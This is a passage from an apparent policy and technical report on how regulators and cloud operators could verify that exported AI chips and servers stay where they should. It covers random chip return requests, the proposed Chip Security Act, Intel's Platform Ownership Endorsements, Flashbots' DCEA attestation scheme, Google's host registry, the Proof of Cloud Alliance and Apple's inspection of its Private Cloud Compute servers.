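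The inspection report that Avellar and Grunewald describe lists the serial numbers the inspector checked, so it stays close to what the inspector saw. As a second endorsement, it would show that a device with a given serial number was in a given building on a given date, which the chipmaker doesn't know. But only a label would link the report to the device. If the report also listed the public keys of the chips the inspector challenged, the next inspector, even one from a different firm, could check whether the same chips were still there.

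### Calling chips in at random

The Bureau could have owners send in chips for inspection rather than inspect them on site. Avellar and Grunewald call this a random return request. The Bureau would keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, and it or an auditor would pick numbers at random. The owner of each chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Staff there would check the chip against the records and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit.

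Return requests have two advantages over a visit. The request names the chip, so the owner can't steer the inspector towards a few genuine servers. Staff also have the chip in their hands, so nobody can forward a challenge to a real chip somewhere else.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it does not prove this, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records make it harder to send a chip from the wrong country. A smuggler could still carry the chip across the border and then hand it to the courier. However, the Chinese buyer would first have to find that chip among thousands, remove it from a server and give it up, all within a day or so, and few black-market buyers would agree to do this.

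Data centres already remove failed chips, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work. They cite *Story of Two GPUs*, in which Cui and colleagues studied 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or roughly five chips. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that the Bureau could lend owners a replacement from a reserve stock while a chip is away.

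How much the requests add to an owner's usual work depends on the owner's size. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 1,000 of them. With one in ten missing, the Bureau would need 44 requests for a 99% chance of naming a missing chip, as in the earlier warehouse example. At a rate of 0.45%, the owner already replaces about 45 chips a year, so the requests would roughly double the number of removals, to less than two a week. An owner with 100,000 chips who had sold the same share would also face 44 requests, but already replaces about 450 chips a year. A company with 64 chips replaces one about every three and a half years, and may have no staff who do it routinely. The replacement rate also comes from a single site, and could be higher at data centres that run their chips harder or cool them less well.

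The US posts would need more preparation than the data centres, including secure storage, intake procedures and staff who can recognise fakes. Avellar and Grunewald warn in particular about swapped serial numbers. An owner who has sold chip 100 could put its identifier on chip 200 and send that one in. They also mention replicas with the right identifiers. To limit the cost, they suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

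A challenge would expose a replica. To expose the swap, the post would also have to compare the swapped chip's key with chip 100's key, but the proposed registry contains only serial numbers and owners. The post would also need equipment to power up the chip, and a GPU module from a shared board needs a matching board to run.

Keeping the registry accurate is a separate problem. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to include chips that companies resell from one foreign country to another, but doubt that every government and reseller would cooperate. If a company lawfully sold a chip and nobody updated the registry, the request would go to the wrong owner. An inspection body could also report chips to a registry when they enter the country, giving the Bureau a source other than the seller.

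### What the Chip Security Act would require

US law does not currently require any of these checks for exported AI chips in general. The Chip Security Act would require a check of some kind and let the Commerce Department choose which. Members of the House introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The vote came a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, which gave the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

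The committee's version would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law, so that it is possible to reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. It gives periodic on-site audits as an example, although the name suggests something inside the chip. An early text from the House Select Committee on China gave no examples and defined the term as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A U.S. House of Representatives draft added the audits, and the committee kept them.

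Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a revised text in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
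- location checks that measure how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the statements in the second item "attestations", meaning assurances from a company rather than a device's signed answer to a challenge. A US company that makes such an attestation must also show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

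Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it could rely on audits alone for some exports, without requiring those chips to prove their identity. Huizenga's text does not specify who may audit, how auditors get accredited, or whether they must do more than read labels. The word "inventories" might allow owners to count their own chips. But since the mechanism must allow "reliable verification", Commerce would have grounds to insist on independent auditors and a challenge. Random return requests could qualify under the fourth item.

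The text would also allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. This record could become the registry that return requests need. But keeping it is optional, and the text doesn't mention public keys.

The June text is weaker than the committee's in two places. The committee's version requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce would make to Congress. The committee's version also requires a rule that companies report to the Bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, while the June text lets Commerce decide whether to include that duty. Commerce could also waive the requirements altogether on grounds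 of competitiveness and national security, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau to need ten more employees, and its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost at $12 million up to 2031. The new staff would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, but the listed tasks don't include supervising auditors. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that an auditor scheme would need 6 to 14 full-time staff at the Bureau, so the Bureau might have to find more people if Commerce chose audits.

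### Objections to the Act

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits are too predictable, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The Supermicro case supports this, since the defendants allegedly had time to unpack the replicas and relabel them before the officer came.

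The bill wouldn't prevent surprise visits, because an audit can be periodic without following a fixed timetable, and Commerce could write short notice into its rules. A surprise visit would still not be enough if the inspector only read labels.

Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, and the committee's version gives it a year. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess whether better mechanisms are needed, and up to two more to require them, so improvements might not arrive until four years after the Act became law, though Commerce could move faster. Rehman would also make the record of chips compulsory.

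Chip companies object for almost the opposite reason. On March 3, three weeks before the committee voted, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), which represents US chip firms including NVIDIA, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warned that rushing them into law could undermine foreign trust in American chips. CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, joined SIA and others in a letter asking lawmakers to evaluate the technology with experts at NIST before requiring anything.

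This objection has little force against audits, which need no new technology in the chip. Under the committee's version, Commerce could meet the requirement without any on-chip mechanism. Huizenga's June text adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or features such as a kill switch that may hinder the chip. The bill's Senate sponsor, Tom Cotton, seems to want more than audits. His office published a letter that describes the Act as requiring location verification and argues that past concealment methods show the need for more modern solutions.

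There is also evidence that on-chip location checks are feasible. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on H100s and that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing its own. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review about private talks with NVIDIA. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said the company's representatives had replied, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. It is one side's recollection, though it fits what NVIDIA has announced. Neither Foster's account nor a working prototype settles SIA's complaint that the checks are untested on a large scale.

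### The Act in the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. In July 2026, reports emerged that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington objected.

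On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and the full text could appear within days.

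As of December 6, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. The final defence bill could follow the committee's version, Huizenga's June text or another compromise, and both chambers would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Under either known version, Commerce would then have up to a year to write the rule, which would determine who may audit and whether a chip must answer a challenge.

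## Cloud operators and an outside alliance vouching for servers

The company that runs a data centre has staff there every day, keeps the inventory and knows when a server leaves, while an auditor might visit a few times a year. Several schemes let that company, or a group of outsiders, vouch for individual servers to people who will never visit. Most of their designers wanted to protect data from whoever has physical control of a machine. A regulator looking for missing AI chips has a different aim, but it also needs to know whose building a server is in.

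### What a processor's attestation leaves out

A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust the cloud operator not to look at its data. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) reduces the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the server. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD has its own. On request, the server produces a signed report, called a quote, that contains measurements of the CVM's software and shows that the processor is genuine.

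A quote therefore shows what code is running on genuine hardware, but not where that hardware is. A server in a basement can produce a quote as valid as one from a server in a guarded data centre. Intel and AMD designed these protections against attackers who control the server's software, not those who actively tamper with its hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access can defeat such attestations.

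In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue that everyone who relies on a CVM already trusts whoever has custody of the server and should be able to check who that is. They use "Proof of Cloud" to mean any cryptographic proof that the hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group, uses the same name for its registry.

A company that rents a CVM directly from Google can rely on its contract, but its own customers can't. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a genomics firm, an AI provider and an online bank that process other people's data in CVMs. Each company knows where its servers are, but the people whose data it holds have to take its word for it. The problem is worse on blockchains, where the parties may be anonymous competitors with no contracts between them. This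 helps explain why much of the work comes from blockchain companies, including Flashbots, where both Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach work.

Some cloud operators already sign statements about their machines. Microsoft, for example, certifies the virtual TPMs (vTPMs) in Azure's CVMs. A vTPM is a software version of a TPM, and the certificate shows that it runs in Azure. But each operator has its own format, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that these methods don't cover bare-metal servers, which customers rent whole and run with their own software.

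### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an IETF draft dated July 2026, sets out its format. Cloud operators, other owners or the companies that manage servers for them sign the endorsements. Intel does not, although all three authors work there.

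The scheme uses two identifiers. A Processor Registration ID (PRID) belongs permanently to one processor. A Platform Instance Identity (PIID) belongs to a whole server, which may have several processors. The server generates its PIID when it first starts up, and a factory reset replaces it. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer essay on the same subject as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's paper, describes how the identifiers fit together:

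1. The operator collects the PRIDs of the processors in its fleet and keeps them in an inventory.
2. The server generates its PIID, and an Intel-signed manifest lists the processors that belong to the server with that PIID.
3. The operator signs a POE stating that the server with that PIID is its own.
4. A CVM on the server produces a quote, and the verifier compares the PIID in this evidence with the one in the POE.

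When a repair changes the PIID, the operator can use the manifest to check, before signing a new POE, that the processors are still ones it enrolled.

A POE works much like a signed reference to a server's existing key, but it relies on Intel for the link. The operator signs the server's PIID, and Intel's certificate ties that PIID to a key in the server. Someone who only copies the PIID can't produce a valid quote. But a thief with the key that Intel uses to sign certificates could certify a counterfeit server under an endorsed PIID, so the verifier still depends on Intel even with the operator's signature.

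Someone other than the owner may also sign, for instance a provisioning service acting on the owner's behalf. Bronk and colleagues require the checking software to report the owner's name exactly as written, and recommend that it also report who signed. As with platform certificates, the verifier decides which signers to trust. Because the signer need not be the owner, an auditor or inspection body could also sign for servers it doesn't own.

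### When the owner sells the server

Every POE has a start date and an end date. Intel's software for creating POEs sets a five-year lifetime by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise owners to keep the period short. If an operator signs a POE with the default lifetime and someone steals the server a month later, the POE could still match the stolen server for almost five years.

The format has no way to cancel a single POE early. The signer can revoke the certificate for its signing key, but that cancels every POE under the certificate, so Bronk and colleagues suggest a separate certificate for each fleet, customer or batch. A POE can also contain a web address for a newer version, but verifiers don't have to check it.

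Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a server changes hands. The reset gives the server a new PIID, so the old POE no longer matches it. This depends on the old owner carrying out the reset. A thief has no reason to do so, and neither does an owner who has secretly sold the server and wants it to appear that they still have it.

A reset also doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied. Whoever has the copy can still sign evidence that contains the old PIID, and the old POE will match. A verifier would need an up-to-date list of the operator's endorsements to detect this, or Intel would have to revoke the server's certificate.

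POE is at an early stage. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, said that the tools for it had not yet shipped. The post, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual and used to work at Flashbots, argued that operators would hold back until Intel could put the endorsement inside the quote. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a POE generator. That version extracts PIIDs and PRIDs, which is the step before signing.

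### Data Center Execution Assurance

Flashbots' scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), requires the verifier to check two chips. Intel vouches for the processor, and the cloud operator vouches for a TPM by certifying its endorsement key. The verifier also needs evidence that both chips are in the same server.

On a managed machine, the operator runs the hypervisor and gives each CVM a vTPM. One chain of signatures leads from the operator's certificate to the vTPM's endorsement key, then to a signing key in the vTPM, and then to a signed list of the measurements taken as the CVM started. A second chain leads from Intel's root to the CVM's quote, which contains measurements of the same start-up.

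The two lists use different registers, but their contents overlap. For example, the vTPM's registers 2 to 5 cover the operating system's core and its start-up settings, which TDX records in a single register. Software inside the CVM can work out the corresponding values and compare them. If the operator changed the vTPM's list, it would no longer match the processor-signed list, which the operator cannot alter.

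This comparison doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who could certify a vTPM anywhere. Rezabek and colleagues accept this risk and treat the data centre as a neutral party. They argue that an operator caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

### Mixing evidence from two machines

A bare-metal server is harder to check because the customer installs the hypervisor. A dishonest customer could run a CVM on a server at home, rent a second server in a respected data centre, and forward every request for TPM evidence to the rented server. The verifier would receive a genuine Intel quote from the home server and a genuine TPM signature from the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack.

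Comparing measurements is not enough to stop it, since two servers with identical software produce identical measurements. The bare-metal version of DCEA therefore builds a longer chain:

1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the firmware, the host's operating system and the vTPM program. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM, whose endorsement key the operator has certified.
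2. The vTPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers contain the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the vTPM's public key.
3. The CVM puts a hash of the same public key in its Intel-signed quote.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and receives the quote and the vTPM's signed measurements. It checks both chains of signatures, the random number, the hash and the agreement between the two lists.

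If the customer forwards evidence from a server whose vTPM has a different key, the hash in the quote won't match. If the customer alters the host software so the rented server answers for a distant CVM, registers 17 and 18 change and the vTPM's key stops working. The verifier can also time the replies, because forwarding over a long distance adds a delay.

Rezabek and colleagues built the bare-metal version on Google Cloud and report that it adds little delay. They also formally prove that an attacker who controls all of the host's software can't make evidence from two machines pass as evidence from one.

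The proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. This is a significant limitation, because the design was partly meant to address physical attacks on attestation. A forged quote could contain the hash of a real data-centre server's vTPM key. To reject it, the verifier would also need to know which processor belongs with which TPM. A quote contains a hardware identifier, so an operator could publish the pairings or sign a POE for each server.

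### What the two schemes leave uncovered

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach conclude that neither scheme is enough alone. They work for the company behind DCEA, which gives them an interest in the comparison, but they criticize both schemes.

A POE identifies a server's owner but gives the verifier no information about its hypervisor. An insider at the operator could run an altered hypervisor on a properly endorsed server and use it to spy on the CVM from outside. Intel deliberately keeps the PIID the same when the operator updates firmware, so that routine updates don't require new endorsements. A matching PIID therefore doesn't show which host software is running. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using POE to identify the fleet together with bare-metal DCEA, which checks the host software.

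DCEA is harder to adopt. The operator has to give customers access to a TPM and support a measured start-up, which many don't. Flashbots expects some operators to resist because this adds work and may reveal internal details. The verifier needs a list of approved measurements for the hypervisor and firmware. Rezabek and colleagues say the source code for those programs should be public so that outsiders can judge whether they are safe. Start-up measurements also differ between operators, so software that compares them correctly on one cloud may fail on another.

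Both schemes reveal something about the customer or the server. A vTPM's certificates often include the cloud region, and anyone who sees the same PIID twice can tell that the same server produced both quotes. Rezabek and colleagues propose a mathematical proof that would show the certificate belongs to an approved operator without revealing which one, but operators would first have to publish the lists the proof depends on.

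Neither scheme detects when a server is removed from the building. If an operator removes an endorsed server and doesn't reset it or update its records, the server keeps its PIID, its TPM and the certificates for both. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe the result as a snapshot that relies on the operator's inventory. In the long term, they propose new hardware that derives its keys from physical variations in the chip and has a design that outsiders can verify. According to the Ritual employee's post, such hardware is years away.

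### Google's host registry

Google's scheme is simpler and already in use. Every TDX quote comes with an Intel certificate that contains the server's PPID (Platform Provisioning ID), which identifies one Intel server platform. Google publishes a record for each of its TDX hosts, so anyone with a quote can confirm that the server is Google's by finding the record for its PPID.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a guide for customers, shows an example record with two fields. One gives the server's location as "us-central1", a region of the United States that contains several data centres. The other gives the date when Google last provisioned and verified the server's attestation certificates. The record doesn't show whether anyone has looked at the server since that date.

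The example record contains no signature, so it isn't an endorsement in the strict sense. The verifier trusts it because it comes from Google's website over a secure connection. An advantage over a POE is that the verifier gets the current record directly from Google, so the holder of the server can't substitute an older one. But a verifier without an internet connection can't use the registry, and a saved copy wouldn't prove to a third party that the record came from Google. Google doesn't explain in its guide when it removes a record, which would matter if a server were sold or stolen.

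A second check links the quote to one customer's virtual machine. Google puts a hash of the project number, the location and the machine's number into a field of the quote, and the checking program recalculates it. This prevents a customer from presenting a quote from someone else's virtual machine. The hash contains no secret, so a person running their own server could copy it. The check is therefore useful only after the PPID lookup has shown that Google controls the host.

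Flashbots has added the PPID lookup, which takes a single web request, to its own checking software. It would still prefer POEs because any hosting company could issue them, whereas this registry covers only Google's servers.

### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

Smaller hosting companies may have no such registry and no plans to issue POEs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an outside group, tries to cover their servers by maintaining a registry that links the hardware identities of individual servers to the facilities that house them. Its *Proof of Cloud Website*, the project page for the alliance's site, lists two members, Secret Network and Phala Network, which both run confidential-computing services for blockchain users. Others have joined since, including zkVerify, which checks cryptographic proofs for blockchains.

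The alliance has defined three levels of verification, which the Ritual employee's post describes:

| Level | How the alliance checks the server | Status in the 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control | In use |
| 2 | The server passes a cryptographic test based on DCEA | Not deployed |
| 3 | The alliance monitors the server continuously | Not deployed |

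According to zkVerify (2025), several alliance members check and sign each entry, nobody can approve or change one alone, and members can add entries but not delete them. zkVerify says members check servers through audits, facility visits and direct attestations. iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, a page from another member, compares an entry to a car's vehicle identification number and mentions plans for a browser extension that would show users a blue tick.

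zkVerify took part in the first admission ceremony, at the Devconnect blockchain conference, together with the founders of Phala and the chief executive of Secret Network. They tested five servers at two European hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb. The participants ran scripts prepared in advance, sent each server random challenges, and verified its TDX quotes as they arrived. They compared hashes of their results to confirm that everyone had seen the same thing, and exchanged files for a later audit.

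These steps show that five genuine TDX servers answered that day, but not where they were, because a quote contains no location. Something else must have linked the servers to OVH and Leaseweb, such as a visit, a rental contract or a statement from the hosting company, but zkVerify doesn't describe it. That link matters most, because anyone can verify a TDX quote without an alliance.

Level 1 is also slow, because people have to check each server individually. According to the Ritual employee's post, users could submit a quote on the alliance's website, which relied on services run by Phala and another member, Nillion. The public could not yet search the registry, although zkVerify had described it as open to anyone. Users therefore had to accept the website's answer without seeing who had signed an entry or on what evidence.

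### Whether a listed machine is safe

A PPID lookup identifies a server but doesn't rule out tampering. The table compares what would happen in four situations if the verifier used only one scheme and the server's quote was otherwise valid.

| Situation | POE | Bare-metal DCEA | Google's registry | Alliance, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server at home that nobody has endorsed or listed | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
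| Altered hypervisor on a listed server | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Listed server moved elsewhere, records unchanged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Hardware tampering inside the data centre | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The reply to the last case is that data centres are good at keeping people out. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. Several people would probably notice an attacker bringing equipment in, attaching it to a running server and leaving with the results. This security is a reasonable defence against a stranger but a weaker one against a government, which can order an operator to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer.

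It also doesn't cover what happened before the server arrived. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the machine by then. That assumption may be safe for servers Google buys new, but a small hosting company might buy second-hand ones. A factory reset on arrival would at least retire the old identity, and an operator could inspect each server before signing for it, as Apple does with its AI servers.

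### Signers with something to gain

The alliance's members can profit from the entries they sign. On October 28, 2025, Phala (2025) told customers of its paid cloud service that the new physical attacks did not threaten them. It gave as one reason Proof of Cloud, which it said let anyone "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately". zkVerify reported the first official ceremony seven weeks later, and continuous monitoring was still only a plan in 2026. Phala also said it attests its servers continuously, but a server that had moved would produce the same quotes as before.

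Phala therefore benefits when its servers are on the list and would lose business if another member removed them. To guard against false entries, the alliance requires several members to sign. Some members compete for the same customers, so one might want to expose another's false entry. But they also benefit from public confidence in this kind of hardware, and each may need the others to approve its own servers. Publishing the evidence for each entry would help more than adding signatures, because outsiders could then check whether anyone had visited the site.

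Cloud operators have a similar conflict if the verifier is an export regulator. The argument that reputation keeps operators honest concerns customers' data, where Google has little to gain from spying and a great deal to lose. But a company that illegally sells its AI servers could make a large profit, and its own endorsement would help to hide the sale. It could sign a POE, ship the server abroad without a reset, and let the server answer every challenge from there. The regulator therefore needs a signer who doesn't own the server, which the POE format allows, and short validity periods, so that the signer has to confirm regularly that the server hasn't been moved.

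### From processors to accelerators

All four schemes identify a server by its main processor or its TPM. If someone removed the GPUs from an endorsed server and sold them, the server's PIID, PPID and TPM would stay the same.

Some parts of the schemes would carry over easily to accelerators. An operator could sign a statement about an H100's identity key, or publish the key in a registry like Google's, and the verifier could then challenge the chip directly. The alliance's method would also work, since members visiting a facility could check its accelerators as well as its processors.

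The factory reset would not work for the H100. The chip's key is permanent, so a seller can't give it a new identity that the old endorsement no longer matches. Endorsements for accelerators would need short lifetimes, or a registry that the verifier checks every time.

DCEA's main requirement is a processor that records the CVM's start-up in registers that match the TPM's. AMD's current technology measures only the initial launch, although Flashbots suggests including hashes of later software in the start-up settings as a partial substitute. Arm has designed suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercial hardware with them. An accelerator doesn't start up a virtual machine, so there is nothing to compare with the TPM's list.

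POE is Intel's format, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach see no reason other makers couldn't adopt the idea. According to the Ritual employee's post, nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's CVMs.

For now, customers check processors and accelerators separately. When CENSUS, a security company, evaluated CVMs with H100s on Google Cloud, it used Intel's attestation service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes checks of the GPU's driver and firmware but doesn't mention a registry of Google's GPUs. A customer can confirm that the processor is in a Google server and that the GPU's attestation came from a genuine H100, but has no record from Google that the H100 belongs to that server.

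The CVM could supply part of this link. NVIDIA's driver opens a protected connection to each GPU, and the CVM's measurements can show that the driver is genuine. The CVM could challenge the GPUs over that connection and put a hash of their responses in its own quote, which has a 64-byte field for such data. The verifier would then have one signed document linking the GPUs' keys to a processor with a known owner. As in the example of eight accelerators, someone might still forward the messages to a GPU elsewhere. But they would have to keep that GPU connected and able to respond whenever the verifier ran a check, which would make it harder to sell the chips and still pass.

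## Apple's inspection of its own AI servers before certification

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple inspects each PCC server at the factory and again at the data centre before issuing the certificate that lets the server receive users' data.

A PCC server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so a server that has been tampered with could copy the decrypted request. Apple's threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server, in the supply chain or the data centre.

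Apple designs the chips in these servers, so its certificate is not strictly a second endorsement. It is still a useful model for one, because none of the schemes described so far includes such close inspection of the hardware before signing.

### From the factory to the certificate

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 blog post that introduced the service, describes four steps:

1. At manufacture, Apple inventories the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
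2. Apple seals the server and activates its tamper switch.
3. At the data centre, several Apple teams re-examine the server and cross-check data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in the UID of the server's Secure Enclave.

The Secure Enclave is a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, and the UID is a secret unique to each one. Apple says nobody can duplicate or extract the keys that decrypt requests. Like a platform certificate, the PCC certificate refers to keys the hardware already has, but Apple also keeps a physical record of the machine that contains them.

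The *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives more detail on the last two steps. It is an audit by the accountancy firm EY and includes Apple's own description of the process. Apple's certificate authority is offline and signs certificates in batches at what Apple calls ceremonies. Each ceremony may cover thousands of servers and requires staff from three separate Apple teams. The staff first confirm that they have an approved version of the software toolkit that runs the checks. Every server must then pass five checks before the authority signs its certificate.

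The checks are meant to confirm that the server arrived exactly as it left the factory. The chip must be authentic and untampered, and the configuration must meet Apple's published policies. The toolkit also compares measurements of each server's software with a public log of approved releases. Someone who doubts a result can rerun one check on one server, or repeat it by hand outside the toolkit.

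### Why the examination comes first

Unlike a chipmaker, Apple signs a server's certificate only after the finished server has reached the data centre and passed inspection. The certificate therefore records both that the hardware holds a certain key and that Apple inspected it.

Someone could open a server in transit and add a small device that copies data from the main board. The Secure Enclave would still answer challenges correctly, and the software measurements might not change. A parts list like Dell's would miss the device if the device didn't report its presence. A broken seal, a triggered switch or a difference from the factory images could reveal it.

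Apple issues a server's certificate only after the server passes inspection, so a lost or unexamined server can't join the service. If Apple had signed at the factory, an altered server would arrive with a valid certificate, and Apple would have to discover the alteration and revoke the certificate.

The phone that later checks the certificate can't access the images or repeat the inspection, so it relies on Apple never signing a certificate for an uninspected server. If a corrupt employee issued one anyway, it could look the same as any other certificate. According to Apple's description in the EY report, the ceremony therefore includes a check that the signing hardware has issued no certificates outside these ceremonies.

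The inspection could also miss a part that someone planted before the factory record was made, because the record would include it, as Dell's parts list would. Apple could detect such a part by comparing the images with its own design, but it doesn't specify in its post what it compares them with. After certification, the seal and tamper switch have to reveal any intrusion. Apple doesn't explain there what the switch does when someone opens the case.

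### How a user's device refuses a server

When a phone needs PCC, a load balancer offers it a small group of servers. The phone checks that each has a valid certificate and that its attested software matches a release in the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. A server without a certificate cannot read the request, even if it is in Apple's data centre and the load balancer offered it.

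In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on an iPhone and a Mac. They found that a background program on the device validates the server's attestation and sends the request. They had to work from compiled programs because Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from it to confirm that the two match.

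The researchers also found that PCC servers accepted a user's access token after its signature had been overwritten with zeros, although Apple's published code checks that signature. These tokens authorise users, not servers, so the flaw doesn't let an uncertified server in. The researchers found it by sending altered tokens from their own computer, but outsiders have no comparable way to test whether Apple images every server.

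The phone may not check every server itself. Apple's PCC security guide includes a chapter on servers that validate other servers "on behalf of a user's device", according to a copy of the guide's contents list from July 2026 held by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. In those cases, the user relies on the validating server to reject any that lack proper credentials.

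Apple also limits the damage from a tampered server that passes inspection. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so it can't direct a particular person's requests to a particular server. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and the phone encrypts each request so that only 50 of them can decrypt it. If the load balancer spreads requests evenly, one tampered server could decrypt about 0.5% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

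### Who watches and who signs

Apple fills nearly every role in this process.

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Designs the chip and the server | Apple |
| Images and re-examines the server | Apple |
| Guards the building | Apple, or one of three data-centre companies |
| Monitors the re-examination | An outside observer whom Apple's post does not name |
| Signs the certificate | Apple, with staff from three of its teams |
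| Writes the software that checks the certificate | Apple |
| Audits the process | EY, which Apple commissioned |

Requiring three teams makes it harder for one corrupt employee to admit a bad server. It gives no protection if Apple's management wants to admit one, or if a government orders the company to. The user can't require an additional signature, because Apple's software decides which certificates the phone accepts.

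The observer is the only outsider Apple's post mentions at the inspection. Apple says the observer is not affiliated with it and monitors the process at the data centre. The post mentions no observer at the factory, where Apple takes the images. It also doesn't specify whether the observer examines servers or only watches Apple's staff, whether they can stop a ceremony, or whom they report to, and it mentions no published findings. In a later post, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it gave third-party auditors early access, again without naming them in that passage.

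An honest observer can still deter cheating, since Apple's staff would have to deceive or recruit one more person. But the published process doesn't include a signature from the observer, so the phone can't verify that the observer was there. If a server missed a check and the observer objected, Apple could still sign the certificate and the phone would accept it.

The observer could get that power by signing the list of certificates at the end of each ceremony, if phones then required both signatures. One signature could cover thousands of servers, so this would add little work. But the observer could vouch only for what they had seen. Someone who watched the toolkit report thousands of passes would know that the checks ran, but not that the machines matched their images.

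EY signed an opinion, dated June 25, 2026, that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. This is evidence that Apple follows its procedure, and it comes from a firm that must meet professional standards of independence. The opinion covers the process over a year, not individual servers, so a phone couldn't use it to decide whether to accept a particular server. EY doesn't mention the observer, and neither company says whether EY fills that role.

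Apple rents space from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC and relies on them for physical security there. EY did not examine those sites in its audit. Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year and expects them to keep camera footage for 90 days and review who has access every quarter.

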